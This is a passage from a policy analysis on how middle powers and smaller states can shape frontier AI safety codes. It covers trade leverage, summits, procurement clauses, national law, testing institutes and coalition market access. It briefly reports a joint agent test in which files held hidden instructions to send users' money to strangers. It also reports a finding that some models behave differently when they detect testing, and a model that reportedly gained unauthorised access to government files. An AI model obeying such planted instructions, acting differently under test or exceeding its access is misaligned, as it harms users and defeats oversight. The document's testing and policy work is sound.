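The writers disagree less about whether middle powers have leverage than about whether they could bear the consequences of using it. Leicht acknowledges "real leverage" but calls using it "economically suicidal". Brookings argues that governments should not treat this leverage as a means of pressure at all, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The United States could respond by restricting chips and cloud services, and its export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American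 technology.

Threatening to stop deliveries would also be a clumsy way to obtain a safety measure. Suppose the Netherlands demanded that every frontier developer admit outside testers for 20 days before a release. Stopping ASML's exports would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea long before it hurt a developer that already had its data centres. Machines already delivered would also keep working. South Korea's waivers suggest that a supplier country can more easily win an exemption for its own companies than a rule for everyone.

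### How much revenue depends on these markets

Macron's argument at Evian relies on foreign customers as a source of leverage. Such leverage is plausible over companies. Brookings notes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology firms behave, and most leading developers signed the EU code. The strength of this leverage depends on how much of each developer's revenue comes from the states that might act together, which public debate has mostly left out.

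The revenue a developer earns in middle powers affects their leverage, but it may not be enough to secure compliance. If a hypothetical developer earned $5 billion a year in a group of middle powers, and meeting their safety terms would cost it $500 million, it would normally comply, since leaving would cost ten times as much. If it earned only $300 million there, it would leave. But if the US government forbade it to share test results with foreigners, it might have to give up even the $5 billion.

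In June the US government interrupted foreign sales for more than two weeks over a security concern. This weakens Macron's argument as it applies to governments, although the quick reversal suggests that the cost also mattered.

To have leverage, customers also need an alternative supplier. Chinese models with downloadable weights are cheap and nearly as capable as the best American ones, so a country could threaten to switch. The threat might win it a lower price or more reliable access. It would be less useful for safety, because the country would have no more say over how Chinese models are made than over how American ones are.

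### Whether Washington and Beijing will agree without others

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks with each other. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to reopen a dialogue that had been suspended since 2024. In September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel is meant to keep an accident or a misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis.

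By mid-November the channel was still not working, and communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The codes of conduct for developers do not cover such decisions.

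Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety rules. One analyst told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of further safety talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

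The two powers have held these talks without a broker, which counts against the idea that they need one. Tran's argument would be stronger if the two powers tried to verify a promise about AI models, which is much harder than agreeing to warn each other. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests that Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could play a smaller role by hosting emergency contacts if the official talks stall.

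An agreement between two governments would also leave much uncovered. For example, a warning channel between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily alert Australia, whose prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

### Whether middle powers want the same things

The lists of signatories suggest that middle powers are divided. Of the nine that signed the San Francisco Declaration, only Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were on the first list of countries supporting the Nordic call, and none of the nine signed the Paris Call. Japan and South Korea, which Brookings sees as Europe's main partners, signed the San Francisco Declaration but neither of the other two texts. European countries also disagree among themselves. France, for example, at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica.

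A government can sign more than one text, so the lists of signatories may exaggerate the differences. But the governments also have different priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the UN's AI meeting in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups chose safety. The Emirates have built their AI policy around access to American technology and could lose a great deal in a dispute over safety. Canada hosts Cohere and might hope that rules burdening larger rivals would bring the company customers.

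A broad coalition that tried to dictate how American companies train their models would probably split as soon as Washington offered some members better access. A coalition with a narrower request would be easier to hold together. For example, Australia, Japan and Norway could all ask developers to report serious incidents to every affected government, without settling their differences over chips or choosing between Washington and Beijing. Reporting incidents would also burden a developer far less than delaying a release, so the governments would need less leverage to get developers to agree.

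## How a smaller state can influence a code

A smaller state needs little bargaining power to request incident reports, but it usually needs more to influence what a code contains or to make companies follow it. The least demanding methods take one official's time, while the most demanding can lead to a trade dispute with the United States.

### Hosting a summit or chairing a group

The host of a summit chooses the agenda and the guests, and usually prepares the first draft of any agreement. A state needs diplomats and a venue to do this, but it doesn't need an AI industry. Japan's chairmanship of the G7 helped decide where governments negotiated the Hiroshima code, and India used its summit to obtain promises about language testing.

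Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. In January 2026 it confirmed that it was willing to host, and it already had the money, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations.

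Switzerland left a meeting of heads of state and government out of the 2027 Geneva AI summit to keep the cost down, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. This could be a mistake. Ministers can also sign a text, as they did in Seoul, but company heads may be less willing to make promises, or even to come, if no national leaders are there. The government also plans to ask companies for money. It has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda or the results, and publishing who paid and how much would make that easier to believe.

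The Geneva summit's two official priorities, prosperity for all and trustworthy, safe use, are broad enough to fit almost any outcome, including one that requires nothing of developers. But other states can try to make them more specific. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, describes preparatory events and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. A government that couldn't afford to host a summit could hold one of these events on a single subject, such as incident reports, and bring a draft to Geneva.

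### Supplying drafters and experts

Experts can influence a code while its text is still easy to change. A state needs to pay for a few specialists' time, perhaps for a year, and they must be people whom other specialists take seriously. The state also needs an invitation, which the G7 did not extend to most governments in 2023.

A smaller state may find it easiest to influence a code through the scientific work that comes before it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chairs from Montreal, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report reviews evidence and sets no rules, but its findings can affect which rules are sensible. For example, it found that some models can distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, so a code that relies on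 testing before release has to account for this.

One nominee among more than 30 has limited influence, and a good scientist may not argue for what their government wants. Singapore gained more by combining expertise with hosting, because ministers then started from a document developed there. In 2025 it brought researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research, then used their list, the Singapore Consensus, as the basis for a ministers' meeting, according to The Korea Herald's *Singapore's MERaLiON, Southeast Asia's empathetic Large Language Model, Breaks New Ground* (2025).

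### Asking home companies to report

A ministry needs only some letters and phone calls to ask companies to fill in the OECD's questionnaire. Asking seems to work, since Japan supplied the most reports in 2025 and France in 2026, each after promoting the scheme.

Companies do most of the work that a code requires. Bogen and colleagues heard that small and medium-sized firms may lack the staff and policy knowledge to take part. Companies that build on someone else's model also struggled to answer questions about training data, because only their supplier had that information. A ministry could help by running a workshop or paying for a few days of advice.

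In most smaller states, however, the request doesn't reach the companies that develop advanced AI. A government that received reports from all its country's banks and telephone companies would learn something about how they use AI, but nothing about how OpenAI tests a model. The companies must also be based in an eligible jurisdiction, which excludes those in Kenya and Indonesia.

### Making a report a condition of public contracts

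As a customer, a government can influence foreign developers. Bogen and colleagues suggested favouring bidders that have a meaningful report. They give no example of a government that has done this, so the case here is invented.

A health ministry spending $30 million on software that summarises patient records could give 5 points out of 100 to bidders that have published a report in the past year, and ask each of them for proof of two statements in it. The ministry would need staff who can read the reports critically, and it might pay more if the cheapest bidder loses. But 5 points could decide a close contest, so a serious bidder would probably write the report.

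The ministry also has to ask about the model inside the product. The bidder will often be a local software firm that rents its model from a frontier developer, so a report on the firm's own procedures would miss most of the risk. The firm could ask the developer for a report, but a small customer may not get an answer.

Because of the OECD's eligibility rule, a Kenyan ministry that required bidders to have a report in the OECD's register would shut out Kenyan companies and favour Microsoft. The ministry could avoid this by accepting the same answers published on a company's own website.

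Several governments could use the same clause. Ten ministries that each spent $30 million would together offer suppliers $300 million, and each supplier would need only one report for all ten. Brookings proposes binding, reciprocal procurement among middle powers, though mainly to reduce their dependence. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives wants procurement rules to require human oversight of the AI a government buys and to ensure that outsiders can audit it. It points out that existing laws often allow governments to do this.

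### Writing a code's duties into national law

A parliament can copy a code's list of duties into a statute, which saves a small ministry much of the drafting. Enforcing the statute is harder, because the state needs a regulator that understands the subject and some power over companies with no office in the country.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which its parliament passed in December 2024, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country, which gives the government someone to contact. But the Act set the maximum fine at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer. The law will have to rely mainly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government and avoid a public finding against them.

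Britain may legislate on a single duty, which is to report serious AI incidents. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider how to make this a legal requirement for companies. This is probably the best duty for a smaller state to copy, because developers that follow the EU code already have to prepare such reports and could send them to one more government with little extra work. That government could then at least warn its own hospitals and banks.

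Any such law may come up in trade talks. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a study that found 260 complaints by ten American technology lobby groups to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. The largest group concerned limits on moving data across borders, so the total doesn't measure opposition to safety rules. But to protect its farmers or carmakers, a country that depends on exports to the United States might well drop a legal obligation it had placed on OpenAI.

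### Running or sharing a testing institute

An AI security institute lets a government find out for itself what a model does. It is expensive because it needs computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. It also needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release.

Singapore has gone further than most small countries in obtaining that cooperation. On 12 June 2026 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, signed a memorandum with Microsoft on developing ways to test models, including in different languages. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* reports that the two will explore access to frontier models. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading developer in the way Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but Microsoft offers other companies' models through its cloud service.

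Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry on 14 October. The memorandum provides for technical exchanges to evaluate Anthropic's models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. The newspaper's accounts of the two agreements mention no right to test every model before release or to delay a release.

Few small states could offer Anthropic as much as Singapore can. By the company's count, Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in Claude use relative to population. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. There is no sign that Singapore attached safety terms to its investment, but an investor of this size can presumably get a meeting with the company.

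### The network of institutes

States that can't afford all this can share the work. Since November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States have belonged to a network of government testers. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

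Members have run three joint tests. One of the first two checked whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili (GovInsider, *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*). The third tested AI agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Britain led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

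In Singapore's part, the testers gave two models tasks in nine languages, with simulated tools such as a file reader or a payment service. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the crime or did the harmless work safely. Two other models and human annotators judged what the agent did.

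| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks the agent passed, average across languages** | About 46% | About 23% |
| **Range across languages** | About 33–57% | About 14–35% |

These scores are low, though an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete it. English did only slightly better than the other languages overall, and not in every category. The automated judges were a clearer problem, because they disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and tended to be too lenient. Disagreement was most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A developer that relies on automated grading in Kiswahili could therefore miss unsafe behaviour that a Kenyan annotator would catch.

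Kenya, which has no frontier developer, contributed ten fraud tasks of its own, including phishing and impersonation, and wrote the accompanying tools. This cost far less than an institute that can test models by itself. Australia also kept its costs down by borrowing expertise. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists researchers from the national science agency and several outside organisations.

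The exercise put little pressure on developers, however. Its aim was to improve testing methods, so Seah and colleagues did not name the models, and no company had to answer for a bad result. They also ran each combination of model and language only once, on 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points meant about three tasks.

### Who influenced the network's first guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more likely to influence codes through its methods. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which explains how to choose an existing test, get a model to show its full ability, run the test and find errors. The guidance leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents and studies of whether a model helps people do harm, which are the tests most relevant to the dangers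 named in the Hiroshima code.

The text shows the influence of several members. It refers testers who are setting objectives for a business to Singapore's guide for testing applications, and notes that the EU code requires valid and reproducible evaluations. But it relies most on a draft by the American standards agency, NIST, which it cites throughout.

The US agency NIST (2026) reported in February that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the efforts of NIST's own AI centre, and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Members with a good draft ready seem to have the most influence. This gives Singapore a chance, but leaves most small governments commenting on drafts written by others.

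Members can also suggest subjects for later guidance. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes three essays that members published alongside the guidance. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about how much testers should disclose, and France about testing with few resources. France's advice, which suits poor states well, is to begin with the decision the testing will inform, run a light test, and test further only if that test finds something.

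IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposes that the network's members agree on what a company's safety framework should contain. The network could contribute more to codes if it took up this proposal. A common standard would give members such as Kenya a say in the content of these frameworks, which the Seoul pledges did not give Kenya.

### Working on technical standards

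Technical standards can supply the detail that codes leave out. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), countries vote through their national standards bodies, and a small country's vote counts as much as a large one's. The main obstacle is time, because drafting takes years. A company can send engineers to every meeting, while a small ministry struggles to send one official to a few.

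Singapore has started with a domestic scheme to accredit firms that test AI systems. IMDA's AI Verify Foundation announced the scheme in May 2026 and plans to launch it by the third quarter. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the foundation saw the shortage of qualified testers as a chance to help set standards. The scheme is free and assesses firms' technical competence against guidelines such as IMDA's.

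Better testing is needed. Alex Leung of Vulcan, one of the interested firms, told the newspaper that many testers may only run public datasets or generic attacks against a client's system. A proper test would also cover the system's tools, data and likely attackers.

IMDA published its guide to testing applications in January 2026, and by July the network was citing it. In October IMDA added a guide to testing agents, written with government agencies and more than 20 companies that use or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft (The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*). Neither guide is an international standard yet, but if ISO wants a text on testing agents, Singapore will have one that large developers helped to write. Singapore has also mapped its testing framework onto NIST's, so a company that follows one can see how far it meets the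 other.

### Making access to a joint market conditional on safety

A smaller state's most forceful option is to keep unsafe models out of its market. In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed in a Project Syndicate commentary that middle powers do this together (summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states. A developer would get access to the combined market only if it tested its models before deployment and let independent auditors check them.

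LaForge and Orr also want these countries to share testing facilities and incident reports, and to agree on red lines for frontier AI in time for the Geneva summit. They note that more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the Nordic call by then. But India, Japan and South Korea were not among its first supporters. Without them, the coalition would consist mostly of the EU, which can already withdraw a model from its market.

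A simple calculation shows what such a threat might achieve. Let G be a developer's yearly gross profit, meaning its revenue minus the direct cost of providing its services. Let s be the share of that profit earned in the coalition's countries, and p the chance that the coalition would exclude the developer for refusing to comply. The developer then expects to lose p × s × G a year if it refuses, so it complies if complying costs less than that per year.

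| Case | G | s | p | Highest yearly cost the company would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairly credible threat** | $20 billion | 10% | 25% | $500 million |
| **Doubtful threat** | $20 billion | 10% | 5% | $100 million |
| **Fairly credible threat, but the largest member leaves** | $20 billion | 6% | 25% | $300 million |
| **One small state alone** | $20 billion | 0.1% | 25% | $5 million |

Outside testing and audits might cost the company $50 million a year. The coalition could get them even with a doubtful threat, but the small state could not get them even with a fairly credible one. To get security measures that cost $400 million, the coalition would need the company to believe its threat.

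### Why the coalition's own losses weaken the threat

A developer threatened with exclusion will consider how much excluding it would harm the coalition. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* says that guaranteed access to frontier models is necessary for productivity growth and effective protection against cyberattacks. If that is right, a coalition that excluded a leading developer would slow down its own companies and might leave its banks easier to hack. A developer that knows this will think exclusion unlikely, because it will expect ministers to back down.

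Some members would also lose more than others. A member whose call centres depend on the excluded model would want an exemption, and the company could encourage it to seek one by promising it a data centre. One exemption would lower s and make the next one easier to request.

Having another supplier raises p, because excluding a developer then hurts the coalition less. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* recommends that middle powers build a credible ability to switch suppliers. But following through on exclusion could make the coalition less safe if it replaced a badly tested model with one that had weaker safeguards.

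A smaller penalty can therefore be more effective than a larger one. Suppose the coalition threatened to fine the company $400 million, and the company saw a 50 percent chance of having to pay. Its expected loss would be $200 million, twice as much as under the doubtful threat of exclusion, and the coalition's hospitals and banks would keep their software. For this reason, the EU's power to fine developers may matter more than its power to ban their models.

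### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes the developer is free to choose, but the US government may decide who gets a model. In June 2026, after restricting Anthropic's models, the government told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview.

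What a testing rule costs a company depends on where the company delays the release. Suppose a coalition of states requires four weeks of testing before release, and a new model would earn an extra $50 million of gross profit a week worldwide. Delaying the release everywhere would cost $200 million. Delaying it only in the coalition's market, a tenth of the total, would cost $20 million, so the company would probably release the model elsewhere first. The coalition's users would get a tested model, but the rule would not stop an untested one from attacking their computers from abroad.

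The effect on development could still be substantial. Leicht is sceptical of foreign leverage but accepts that developers cannot feasibly build a wholly separate AI product for each market. If the coalition's testers found a fault and the developer corrected the model, customers elsewhere would probably get the corrected version too.

The calculation covers a single year, but a threat can lose its force once a state carries it out. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, cites Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by building up its own producers, which weakened Japan's leverage. Japan was a seller, but a coalition of buyers could also lose leverage if a developer it excluded found customers elsewhere and stopped planning for the coalition's market.

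### What two kinds of state can afford

The table compares a rich state with testing expertise, such as Singapore, with a poor one that has a small market and few specialists.

| Instrument | Rich state with testing expertise | Poor state with a small market |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosting or chairing** | Can pay for a summit | Can hold a preparatory event on one subject |
| **Drafters and experts** | Can lend several people for a year | Can nominate one or two, ideally with outside funding |
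| **Reports from home companies** | Cheap, but few of them are frontier developers | Cheap where the OECD accepts them, with little effect on foreign developers |
| **Public contracts** | Can set its own terms on large purchases | Needs a clause shared with other buyers |
| **National law** | Can write and enforce several duties | Can copy a duty to report incidents, but will struggle to punish breaches |
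| **Testing models** | Can run an institute and negotiate access | Can supply tasks and native speakers to a joint test |
| **Technical standards** | Can publish its own guides and send experts for years | Can vote, and comment on the few drafts that matter most to it |
| **Joint market access** | Adds expertise and some revenue | Adds almost no revenue, but can rely on the coalition's audits |

A poor state would do best to start with incident reports and joint testing. Incident reports would give it information it can use at once. For joint testing, it has people who speak its languages and know its common frauds, whom richer members lack. It would need an invitation to the network, where Kenya is the only African member.

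A rich state can make it much easier for others to take part in testing. In the joint test of agents, Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests using its own software and sent the other participants the results, with instructions for judging them. Those participants mainly had to check translations and read what the agents had done, which a small team can do without computing power or an agreement with a developer.
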